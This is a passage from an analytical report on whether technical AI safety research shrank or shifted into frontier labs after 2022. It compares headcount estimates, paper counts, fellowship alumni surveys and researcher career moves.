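# Did technical AI safety work shrink or move into frontier labs after 2022? What the headcounts and paper counts show

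## What is being counted, and three claims that are often confused

Technical AI safety research is scientific, mathematical or engineering work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Policy, advocacy and governance work on the same risks is usually classed as "non-technical". The argument about where safety researchers went after 2022 is about technical work.

Interpretability is one branch of technical AI safety work. A language model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, set during training, and nobody can tell why it gives a particular answer just by reading them. An interpretability researcher might look for the internal pattern that switches on when the model treats a statement as false, suppress that pattern, and watch how the answers change. Alignment training works on behaviour directly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human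 feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could do in the wrong hands or by accident. Testers might give it a practice computer network and see whether it can break in, and the company can use the result to help decide whether to release the model. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found that 59 were on these three kinds of work.

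Those three companies are the main frontier labs ("labs" for short), meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Their safety researchers work beside a much larger staff that builds and sells the models. Outside the labs, safety researchers work at university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; nonprofits, such as Redwood Research; government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute; and start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire. Some also work alone on grants.

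Most comparisons start from 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Within twelve months, the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and announced an institute to test models, and OpenAI had set up a new safety team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Policy organisations multiplied and the labs hired. Comparisons also start from 2022 because the most quoted headcount, which has about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, begins with a detailed estimate made at the time. Because the 2022 base is small, a few dozen extra people look like a large percentage increase.

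The answer matters to anyone deciding where the next researcher or grant should go. Delaney and colleagues argue that funders who ignore what the labs are likely to do may duplicate the labs' work. They also name areas that may progress slowly without outside money or effort, including the risks from AI systems interacting with one another. A government that wants to check the labs' safety claims needs to know how many qualified people work outside the labs. People choosing a job face the question more personally, and it has become more public since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

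### Fell, moved, or grew unevenly

People who complain that safety research "went into the labs" could mean that total effort fell and most of what remains is in companies. They could mean that effort outside the labs fell because researchers left universities and nonprofits for lab jobs. Or they could mean only that the lab share rose while work both inside and outside the labs grew. The lab share is the fraction of all technical safety work done at frontier labs, measured in either papers or full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each work half time on safety count as one FTE.

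Invented numbers show how far apart these claims are. Suppose the field had 100 FTEs in 2022, 20 of them in the labs.

| Invented case | Labs | Outside the labs | Total | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 2025, if total effort fell | 21 | 49 | 70 | 30% |
| 2025, if people moved in | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| 2025, if both parts grew | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |

The lab share can rise from 20% to 30% whether the field loses almost a third of its people or doubles in size, so the share alone doesn't show whether the field shrank or grew.

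The last row also shows that most of the growth can happen outside the labs while the labs still gain share. Of the 100 new FTEs, 60 are outside the labs, but the labs tripled while everyone else grew by three quarters. In a growing field, the lab share rises whenever the labs take a larger part of the new posts than they held of the old ones. Here they took 40% of the new posts after holding 20% of the old.

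Movement is harder to establish than growth or share, because totals show how many people are in each place, not how they got there. In the last row, for example, 30 people might have left universities and nonprofits for the labs while 90 newcomers joined the outside organisations, which gives 80 − 30 + 90 = 140. Many people outside would know a colleague who had gone to a lab, even though the outside had grown by 60. The outside could also shrink because people gave up safety work altogether, while the labs grew by hiring new graduates. The two totals would then be the same as if people had moved from the outside to the labs.

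Some well-publicised moves were from one frontier lab to another. These may matter a good deal to the companies involved, but they don't change the lab share. For example, Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of safety researchers' unhappiness elsewhere after Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's new safety team, became the latest of several leaders to leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

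The three claims therefore need different evidence. Reliable totals for two dates would be enough to confirm or refute the first. The second needs career histories, or at least a sample of them. The third needs researchers inside and outside the labs to be counted by the same rule, and errors in the lab count can change the result a lot. If the 60 lab researchers in the last row were really 120, because the person counting had recognised only half of them, the lab share would be 46% instead of 30%.

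### Headcounts and paper counts

Nearly all the evidence comes from counting either people or papers.

For the usual headcount, an organisational estimate, somebody lists the organisations that do safety work, guesses the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on safety at each, and adds them up. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, following the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for research statistics, defines FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research in a given period, usually a year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A professor who spends one day in five on safety is 0.2 of an FTE. Nobody in AI safety collects timesheets, so the figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and the judgement of the person counting.

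A headcount includes people whose work never appears in public, but it can miss whole groups. A university group that studies how models fail under attack, but has never described itself as an AI safety group, tends to be left out, although its work may be the same as that of a nonprofit with "safety" in its name. Labs are hard to overlook, but an outsider has to guess which of their employees do safety research. Official statisticians also distinguish "researchers", who create new knowledge, from the wider "R&D personnel", which includes the managers, technicians and clerical staff who directly serve the research, as Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, explains. An informal count of a safety organisation can easily switch between the two, which makes a considerable difference for a nonprofit of ten people.

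A paper count takes a set of publications, picks out those about safety, and credits them to institutions by affiliation, the employer or institution an author lists on the paper. Anyone can check it, and because every paper has a date, trends are easier to see than in a headcount. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the venues it covers. That is a 38-fold rise in number but only about a 13-fold rise in share, from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, because the venues accepted roughly three times as many papers in 2025. Even a 13-fold rise is hard to reconcile with a collapse in total effort, at least in work presented at conferences. These totals are not broken down by employer, so they don't show whether the labs' share grew.

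When papers are counted by employer, the result depends on how joint work is divided. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) splits each paper among its institutions in proportion to their authors. Counted that way, there were 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, a corporate share of 37%. Because this figure pools the whole period, it doesn't show whether the corporate share rose or fell.

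Paper counts miss unpublished work, so they probably understate the labs' share of safety research, by an amount nobody outside the labs can measure. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might keep safety results to itself. A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor. Results may also have national security implications, and sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. University researchers depend on publication for their careers and have much less reason to withhold results.

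The two methods can disagree even when both are right, because FTE counts measure where people work and paper counts measure where publications come from. In the earlier invented field of 60 lab researchers and 140 others, if each lab researcher produces one paper a year and each of the others produces two, with no joint papers, the lab share is 30% by FTE and about 18% by papers. A rise or fall in the number of papers per person will widen the gap.

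### What exists in place of a census

No statistical office appears to publish a count of AI safety researchers. Eurostat publishes research staff numbers, in FTEs and by headcount, for business, government, higher education and private nonprofits, and EU law requires member states to report the main figures every year. But these statistics classify research by broad discipline and don't separate out AI safety. A similar table for AI safety would settle a good part of the dispute, although its business column would still combine frontier labs with start-ups.

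American statistics don't count AI safety work separately either. Librarians at Georgetown University note that artificial intelligence has no industry code of its own, and that the nearest code also covers research in agriculture, chemistry and geology. The federal survey of company research does report AI spending. *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts company AI research at $37.0 billion in 2022, out of $691.5 billion for all company research in the country. But the table measures money, broken down by industry and company size, and has no separate figure for safety.

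AI safety papers and researchers are hard to count partly because the field has no agreed boundary. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University set out to track AI safety publications, it found no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. ETO wrote its own deliberately broad definition, had staff label articles according to it, and trained a classifier on those labels to identify safety articles in a large collection of English-language AI articles. It advises readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

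The nearest thing to a register is AI Watch, a privately funded website that has listed people and organisations in AI safety since 2017. Its maintainers say they have no firm criteria for inclusion. A person generally qualifies by publishing original work on the subject, whether an academic paper or a few blog posts, but the site also lists some office managers at safety organisations. The maintainers say that it covers the main organisations and that the people missing are mostly individual researchers, former employees and interns. Many entries also lack the dates on which a person started or left a job. This is the most serious gap for this report, because without those dates nobody can reconstruct who worked where in 2022 or track moves from universities to labs.

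Journalists and analysts have tried to measure safety work at the labs from outside. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated safety staffing at the AI companies and suggested that the people working on AI safety there might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred at most. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, used the labs' public hiring pages, because the companies keep their strategies private but have to advertise vacancies. Job postings show where a company plans to grow, but they are a poor guide to how many people it already employs. A lab that fills its safety posts quickly will also show fewer of them than one that cannot find anybody.

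## The view that the field doubled, mostly outside the labs

People who say that technical safety research doubled after 2022 nearly always rely on two lists of organisations by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who writes about AI safety. He posted them online in September 2022 and September 2025. The first adds up to 277 technical FTEs, which he rounded to 300. The second, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), adds up to 604, which he rounded to 600. Over the same period, his figure for non-technical work rose from about 100 to about 500.

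McAleese didn't calculate a lab share, but his lists name the employers, so the share can be worked out from them. The labs have 55 of the 277 FTEs in 2022 and 90 of the 604 in 2025. On these figures, the labs grew but their share fell from about 20% to about 15%. The evidence for this fall is much weaker than the evidence for the field's growth, because the share depends on how completely each list covers the organisations outside the labs.

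### How McAleese made the lists

In 2022 McAleese counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He left out work on nearer-term problems such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His "researchers" included engineers and analysts as well as scientists. He trusted an organisation's own web page listing its researchers most, followed by what people who worked there told him, a count of authors on its publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures. For DeepMind he counted the different authors on publications tagged as safety work. For OpenAI he did the same after picking out the safety publications by hand. An author count is only a rough guide to FTEs, since someone who helps with one safety paper a year counts the same as someone who works on safety full-time.

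Each row of the 2022 list has a best guess of the number of FTEs, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating. Redwood Research has a best guess of 12, a range of 10 to 20, and a high confidence rating. Anthropic has a best guess of 15 and a range of 5 to 40, and is the only technical row with a low confidence rating.

The overall range, 99 to 558, comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total could be near either end only if almost every guess was wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be more like 200 to 375. They probably aren't fully independent, because a stricter or looser definition of safety research would change many rows at once.

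The largest row for 2022 is "other", with 80 FTEs and a range of 15 to 150. McAleese originally used a row for people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, but a reader noticed that about half of the top authors worked at organisations already on the list. He then went through roughly six months of authors by hand and kept only those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, students writing master's or doctoral theses on safety, and people in training programmes such as MATS.

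For the 2025 list, McAleese found organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool from Google, and then visited their websites himself. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data with him. The final number for each organisation was, in his words, "an intuitive guess" based on its public pages and output. This list has no ranges or confidence ratings, so a reader can't tell which rows he counted and which he guessed.

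The 2025 list also has a somewhat broader scope. It includes several AI security start-ups, such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI. Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, was only on the non-technical list in 2022 but is on both lists in 2025.

### The lists sorted by employer

McAleese grouped the 2025 organisations by research topic. For the table below, this report regrouped his published rows by type of employer and left out three organisations that he marks as having closed in 2024.

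| Employer | FTEs, 2022 | Share, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 55 | 20% | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 68 | 25% | 136 | 23% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 51 | 8% |
| Start-ups | 26 | 9% | 73 | 12% |
| Nonprofits and named independents | 48 | 17% | 254 | 42% |
| "Other" | 80 | 29% | no such row | n/a |
| Total | 277 | 100% | 604 | 100% |

In 2022 the lab row consists of DeepMind (20 FTEs), OpenAI (20) and Anthropic (15). In 2025 it consists of Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5). The labs gained 35 FTEs and everyone else gained 292, so the labs accounted for about 11% of the growth, compared with 20% of all FTEs in 2022.

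A few of the outside groups are hard to classify. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague and a student team at Harvard both count here as university groups. Moving them would change the university and nonprofit rows but not the lab share. Including Meta does affect the lab share slightly. Without Meta, it would be 14% in 2025. McAleese left Meta and Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind, out of the 2022 list because he knew too little about them, so the 2022 lab figure is probably a little low.

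The biggest employer on the 2025 list is a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute. It has 50 technical FTEs, ten more than Anthropic, and didn't exist when McAleese made the first list.

### Where the extra people came from

On McAleese's figures, the organisations outside the labs that existed in 2022 did not hire many people, though a doubling of the field might suggest they did. The next table matches the two lists row by row and uses the founding dates in the 2025 list to separate new organisations from old ones that he had missed.

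| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 55 | 90 | +35 |
| Outside organisations named on the 2022 list | 142 | 138 | −4 |
| "Other" | 80 | no such row | −80 |
| Outside organisations dating from 2022 or earlier, but not named on the 2022 list | not counted | 143 | +143 |
| Outside organisations founded in 2023 to 2025 | 0 | 233 | +233 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

The outside organisations named in 2022 had slightly fewer people in total three years later. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sam Bowman's group at New York University had closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had left technical research for advocacy. These three had 28 FTEs in 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley went from 25 to 10, although its own staff pointed out that this drop is doubtful. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs hackathons,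 grew the most, from 4 to 30.

Meanwhile, the three labs on the 2022 list grew from 55 to 85. Anyone who judged the field by the organisations they already knew in 2022 would have seen the labs grow by more than half while the rest did not grow. This may partly explain why so many people believe safety research moved into the labs.

Nearly all the growth outside the labs therefore comes from organisations that the 2022 list doesn't name. Those founded from 2023 onwards have 233 FTEs, and five of them account for 144: the AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Goodfire (29), Apollo Research (19) and Transluce (15). METR and Apollo test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, while Goodfire and Transluce work mainly on interpretability. Almost all of these 233 FTEs are real growth in that the organisations are new, though some of their staff surely did safety work elsewhere in 2022.

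The other 143 FTEs are harder to interpret because they belong to 20 groups and individuals that, by McAleese's own founding dates, were already active in 2022. The largest are MATS and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs each. Stanford's centre opened in 2018, and Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, had already used it as an example of a centre that worked on many relevant problems without ever mentioning alignment. McAleese's addition of the centre to the list in 2025 therefore doesn't represent growth in the field.

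Some of those 143 FTEs were probably counted under "other" in 2022, since that row included MATS participants and doctoral students. The 2025 list has no equivalent row. It names a couple of individuals, such as the independent researcher Steven Byrnes, but is not a full count of people who work alone. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate the growth, and the simplest way to see how much this matters is to change the lists and recalculate.

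| Treatment | FTEs, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 | Growth a year | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 277 | 604 | 30% | 20% to 15% |
| Drop "other" from 2022 | 197 | 604 | 45% | 28% to 15% |
| Add the same 80 "other" FTEs to 2025 | 277 | 684 | 35% | 20% to 13% |
| Replace "other" in 2022 with the 143 missed FTEs | 340 | 604 | 21% | 16% to 15% |
| Keep "other" in 2022 and add all 143 missed FTEs | 420 | 604 | 13% | 13% to 15% |

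Dropping "other" makes the growth look faster and the fall in lab share steeper, so the missing row doesn't produce either result. The missed organisations are a bigger problem. With them added to the 2022 total, the field still grows by 44% to 78% over three years, depending on the version, but the fall in lab share almost disappears or becomes a small rise.

The last row of the table understates growth because it counts people twice if they were in "other" and also belonged to one of the missed groups, and because it assumes that every missed group was as large in 2022 as in 2025. The "as published" row overstates growth because it assumes that none of the missed groups existed except through "other". Growth of 20% to 30% a year seems reasonable, which would mean that the field grew by about three quarters at the low end and a little more than doubled at the high end. Even if the lab figures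 are right, these lists support little more than the conclusion that the lab share was flat or falling.

### Backcasting and the 21% growth rate

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs, but the totals in the two lists rose from 277 to 604 in three years, which is about 30% a year. (It is 31% with 620, the total before McAleese corrected a duplicate row.) The 21% rate is lower because it comes from a fit that doesn't use the 277.

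McAleese wanted a curve from 2010 to 2025 but had counted staff only in 2022 and 2025. He backcast the curve he made in 2025 from the latest figures and the organisations' founding dates, so the result depends heavily on what he assumed about the years in between. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations grow linearly from their founding. Under that assumption, an organisation that started in 2015 and has 10 FTEs in 2025 would have had about 5 in 2020 and about 7 in 2022. In 2025 he switched to a simpler rule, that an organisation has its current size in every year since it began, which gives the same organisation 10 FTEs in every year from 2015.

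The new rule raises the estimates for past years, which lowers the growth rate since then. It gives 386 FTEs in 2022 when applied to the whole 2025 list, including the organisations that later closed, instead of the 277 McAleese counted at the time. Growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. The 21% comes from fitting one exponential curve to all the backcast figures since 2010, including the slow years before 2020.

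A reader who had been in the field in 2015 objected that the curve showed about 50 FTEs that year, when he would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and blamed the constant-size rule. Under that rule, for example, DeepMind counts as having 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year the company started.

The rule is even less suitable for tracking the labs. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all date from 2021 or earlier, so the backcast gives them a combined 85 FTEs in both 2022 and 2025 and cannot show any growth between those years. Each new organisation outside the labs adds people, so the lab share falls from 22% to 15% largely because of the rule. Only the two original counts, made three years apart, are useful for comparing the labs with everyone else.

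The old straight-line rule had problems, but it produced a forecast that can be checked. In 2022 McAleese fitted a curve with growth of 28% a year, which gives 484 technical FTEs for 2025, while the 2025 list has 604. At face value, the field grew faster than the forecast, which already had it doubling in about three years. Some of the difference must come from broader coverage, since the 143 FTEs in previously missed organisations exceed the whole gap of 120.

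### Readers' objections

The most consequential objection came from a member of CHAI, who said that McAleese's method misses university groups that do technical safety work without using the label. He expected this undercount to outweigh any overcount from staff at safety organisations who do other things. McAleese accepted this and gave the example of a researcher who works on language models in general and spends part of the week on new alignment methods, whom his list would miss. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the same reason why his combined total of 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs may be too low.

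The same CHAI member said Chinese groups were notably absent, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The technical list has one identifiable Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese asked for the names of missing organisations so he could add them. The frontier labs on his list are all American or British, so any Chinese university groups he missed would make the true lab share lower than 15%.

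The same person said CHAI's row was also wrong and put its technical FTEs at about 18, not the 10 on the list. With 18, CHAI would have shrunk from 25 to 18 since 2022 instead of losing more than half its people. The 25 was also disputed at the time. McAleese had started with 30, and a reader warned that many people on CHAI's website don't do safety research. If a well-known group with a public staff page can be undercounted by almost half, rows for less visible groups may be no better. But scattered errors of 8 FTEs won't overturn a difference of more than 300 unless most of them are in the same direction.

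Another reader noticed that the estimate listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and asked whether the rows separated the core team from volunteers. The duplication was a mistake, and McAleese replaced both rows with a single row of 30. This lowered the total from 620 to 604, though some copies of the estimate still have the higher figure. The correction makes little difference to the growth rate, but it shows how much informal guesses about one organization's size can vary.

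One reader noticed that McAleese's 2022 curve showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 curve showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, he is presumably missing many such people now, and the reader put the present undercount at 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had indeed added organisations, but that switching to the constant-size rule had also raised the earlier figures.

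The 2022 figures let us separate these two causes. The backcast total for that year is 109 FTEs higher than the original count. Organisations he had previously missed add 143, using 2025 sizes for those he had already listed adds 46, and dropping "other" removes 80. New discoveries therefore matter more than the change of rule, which supports the reader's suspicion, but the undercount looks smaller than the reader proposed. If "other" already included 80 of the 143 missed FTEs, the 2022 list was short by 63, or 23%. If it included none of them, the list was short by 143, or 52%. A similar shortfall today would put the 2025 total at roughly 740 to 920.

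An undercount of the same proportion in both years would not change the growth rate, but it would affect the lab share. The groups that McAleese found late were all outside the labs, and counting more like them would lower the share. But several readers thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and counting the people missing there would raise it.

One reader also wondered whether the curve was levelling off in 2025. McAleese answered that it was still September, so the data didn't include organisations that would start later in the year. This is a reasonable reply for the number of organisations but less convincing for FTEs. The constant-size rule can't capture hiring or layoffs at existing organisations, so the FTE curve would flatten in any year with few new ones.

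### Other estimates from 2022, and later ones

McAleese's 277 was higher than most estimates from the time, which put the technical field in 2022 at between 100 and 200 people. One estimate for 2021 was below 100. Measuring growth from 150 to 604 would show the field quadrupling, but mostly because the first figure is a quick guess and the second comes from a list of organisations.

The most careful cross-check is Hilton's (2023) estimate for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on the problem, but not people still training for it. He made three separate estimates and combined them.

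| Basis of Hilton's estimate | Technical FTEs, mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 76 to 536 |
| Leech's model, which includes academics in neighbouring fields | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's list, slightly recategorised | 267 | 110 to 552 |

Hilton made the first estimate by judging how many of the staff and researchers AI Watch listed for each organisation worked directly on existential risk. The database both overcounts and undercounts people in the field. If its maintainers can't tell which employees of an AI company work on safety, they add everyone they have found there. Hilton also warned that it might include people who had left the field. But a reader who checked it in 2022 couldn't find Conjecture, Apart Research or the Alignment Research Center, all of which were on McAleese's list.

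Leech approached the problem from the other end. He started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, somewhere between 84,000 and 103,000, and estimated what fraction of their work was relevant to controlling very advanced AI. In his formula,

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the part of C that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share that goes directly into short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

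If C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10% (all invented values), the relevant fraction is 0.9%, or about 760 of 84,000 academics. If SL is 5%, the answer halves to about 380. Nobody has measured SL, and Leech warned readers not to trust the model's averages. Still, the model is a useful reminder that a very small fraction of academic AI is large compared with everything on McAleese's list. Hilton's version of the model gives 580 technical FTEs for 2022, and if the labs had 55 of those, their share was under 10%.

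Hilton combined the three results with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very high figure than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of the technical estimates is about 312. Including governance and strategy, he estimated roughly 400 people, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of them were technical. The technical figure agrees well with McAleese's rounded 300, but it is only partly independent confirmation because McAleese's own list was one of the three inputs.

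Hilton's estimate of 400 replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of 300, about two thirds of whom were technical. Hilton said the increase came from a better estimate, which had taken about two days instead of three or four hours, and not from a notable change in the number of researchers.

The same caution applies to the latest figure from 80,000 Hours. Its article on power-seeking AI estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, and its *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives the same figure. That would be several times the 2022 figure of 400. But neither article explains how 80,000 Hours arrived at the estimate, which covers policy as well as technical work, on a wider set of risks than Hilton considered. It is a reason to think that McAleese's total is low, but it can't be used to calculate a growth rate or the share of people working in labs.

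The most recent headcount in McAleese's online archive, which runs to January 2026, is the September 2025 list. It doesn't account for people who have joined or left safety teams since then.

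## The view that researchers moved into the labs

People who say that safety research moved into the labs argue that researchers, especially senior ones, left universities and nonprofits for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that the places they left have been short of mentors ever since. McAleese's totals can't show whether individual researchers moved, so the evidence has to come from their career histories.

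### Why a safety researcher might choose a lab

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) argued that the field needs more people who start organisations. Kidd co-directs MATS, the largest fellowship programme for new safety researchers, which pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for about three months. A reader with long experience of judging grant applications replied that scaling up the field "is just shoveling talent into" the frontier labs. The reader reasoned that labs have the most money to spend on machine-learning researchers and offer some of the most prestigious jobs in the world, so a programme that tries to place its fellows well will end up supplying the labs. The reader also thought that safety researchers at the labs come under pressure to understate the dangers of AI. If so, a move into a lab does harm even when the total number of safety researchers stays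 the same.

The large pay gap is mostly between labs and nonprofits, not between safety work and other work. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Kidd said that safety staff at the labs earn the same as their colleagues. He put a new recruit's pay at roughly $350,000 to $370,000 a year and guessed that many mid-level safety researchers make over $1 million, though he had no private data. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, paid its research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000. METR, another nonprofit, offered more than $300,000 for most roles, so a well-funded outside organisation can come close to a junior lab salary, but it can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for the most sought-after AI scientists in 2025 had pushed some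 pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those offers went to a tiny number of people and are a poor guide to the choice facing an ordinary safety researcher.

Access to the models is a better reason to join a lab for some kinds of safety work than for others. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, government bodies and elsewhere. He distinguished trying out new safety ideas (research) from building them into a product (implementation). An engineer doing implementation has to make a model produce fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Teichman concluded that such work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs".

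Most early-career research doesn't seem to need a lab's computing power. MATS sets aside up to $12,000 of computing per fellow, and Kidd said most fellows spend far less and hardly anyone runs short. This evidence is limited, because people with three months and a modest budget choose projects that fit. A researcher who wants to test an idea while training a frontier model would not apply to do it at MATS.

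Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, which supports the claim about lost mentors. Teichman's interviewees called this shortage a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to hire turn down promising candidates who would need much guidance. When a senior researcher leaves, an organisation can therefore lose several junior posts as well.

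But the shortage of mentors would exist even if no senior researcher had joined a lab. Kidd estimated that applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. When juniors arrive that much faster than anyone can train them, mentors become scarce everywhere, including in the labs. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

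### What fellowship alumni did next

The best career data come from fellowships. For its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni, or 46%, replied. About half of them had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one had a job in capabilities research.

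MATS didn't divide these people by employer. When a reader asked how many had gone to the labs, MATS answered that members of lab safety teams had generally chosen the alignment and control category, as had people doing similar work at nonprofits and elsewhere. It said it was identifying each person's employer and would publish the results separately.

Christopher Clay covered more people with a looser method. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* he collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, and used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who was still in AI safety. He estimated that about 80% were, most of them at nonprofits. In reply to a question, he estimated that a further 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and advised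 readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

| Where fellows went | MATS survey, 72 people | Clay's profiles, 647 people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs at all employers | 49% | about 80%, including independents |
| Independent safety research | 29% | not separated |
| Nonprofits | not separated | over 40% |
| Lab safety teams | not separated | not separated |
| Universities | not separated | not separated |
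| Government | not separated | not separated |
| Capabilities research | 1.4% | not separated |
| Labs, outside the safety teams | not separated | about 4.5% |

Neither source gives the share of fellows who joined lab safety teams, which is the most important number for the argument, but both set an upper limit on it. In the MATS survey, the share was at most 49%, and it was that high only if every job in alignment and control was at a lab. In Clay's data, more than half of the 80% were at nonprofits, so less than 40% of the fellows were in lab safety teams, universities, government, start-ups and independent work combined.

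Clay's ceiling may be too low for technical researchers. About a third of his profiles came from GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which mostly prepare people for policy work or journalism. Those people are probably more likely than machine-learning engineers to end up at a nonprofit. Both samples also over-represent people who stayed in the field, because those who left have less reason to answer a MATS survey or list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

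The figures for capabilities research are low in both, but the 1.4% is not evidence that few alumni went to labs, because a researcher on a lab's safety team would usually be in the alignment category. Not everyone in the capabilities category worked at a lab, either. MATS published the job descriptions of three alumni who had chosen that category, two of whom replied too late to be in the statistics. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, and one of those also worked on alignment. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety.

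A later survey of MATS alumni leaves unclear how many of them work at frontier labs. In 2025, 123 alumni replied, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* sorts 106 of them by cohort. Across all cohorts, 101 people (95%) are in a column labelled "AI safety org" and 86 (81%) are in one labelled "frontier lab", so at least 81 people must be in both. In the newest cohort, all 18 respondents are in the lab column and 17 are also in the other. The analysis defines neither column, and its written summary gives a much lower range, 50% to 80% or more, for people at safety nonprofits and companies. The lab column probably records some looser connection than current employment, such as work with a mentor from a lab, so the 81% should not be read as the share of alumni employed at labs.

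Kidd's more recent total allows a rough check. By January 2026, 446 people had been through MATS, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of them, or about 357, had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers living on grants. McAleese had counted 90 technical safety FTEs at the labs four months earlier. Even if all 90 were MATS graduates, about 267 of the 357, or three quarters, would have to work elsewhere. This depends heavily on the lab figure, which several of McAleese's readers thought was too low. If the labs had 300 safety researchers, only about 57 alumni would have to work elsewhere.

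A bigger problem is that all these people were early in their careers. In the 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20% had a PhD. The median fellow is now 27. The alumni data are good evidence that most newcomers who went through these programmes did not go into capabilities research, and fairly good evidence that many found work outside the labs. But people who think safety research moved into the labs worry mainly about professors and research leads, whom no fellowship survey covers.

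Even among the newcomers, the data show where people were at only one moment in careers that may change quickly. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue for another six months or more after the main programme, and 11% of the people in Clay's sample took a further fellowship. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to put a PhD on hold to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which is the kind of move the view describes. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London. A survey six months earlier or later could have recorded either of them somewhere else.

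### Senior moves in both directions

The clearest senior example is Sam Bowman, who moved from New York University to Anthropic. His alignment research group at the university closed in 2024. Research outside the labs lost more than one person, because a professor's group also provides places for students and recent PhD graduates. How much more it lost depends on whether the group's other members found posts at other universities or followed him into the labs.

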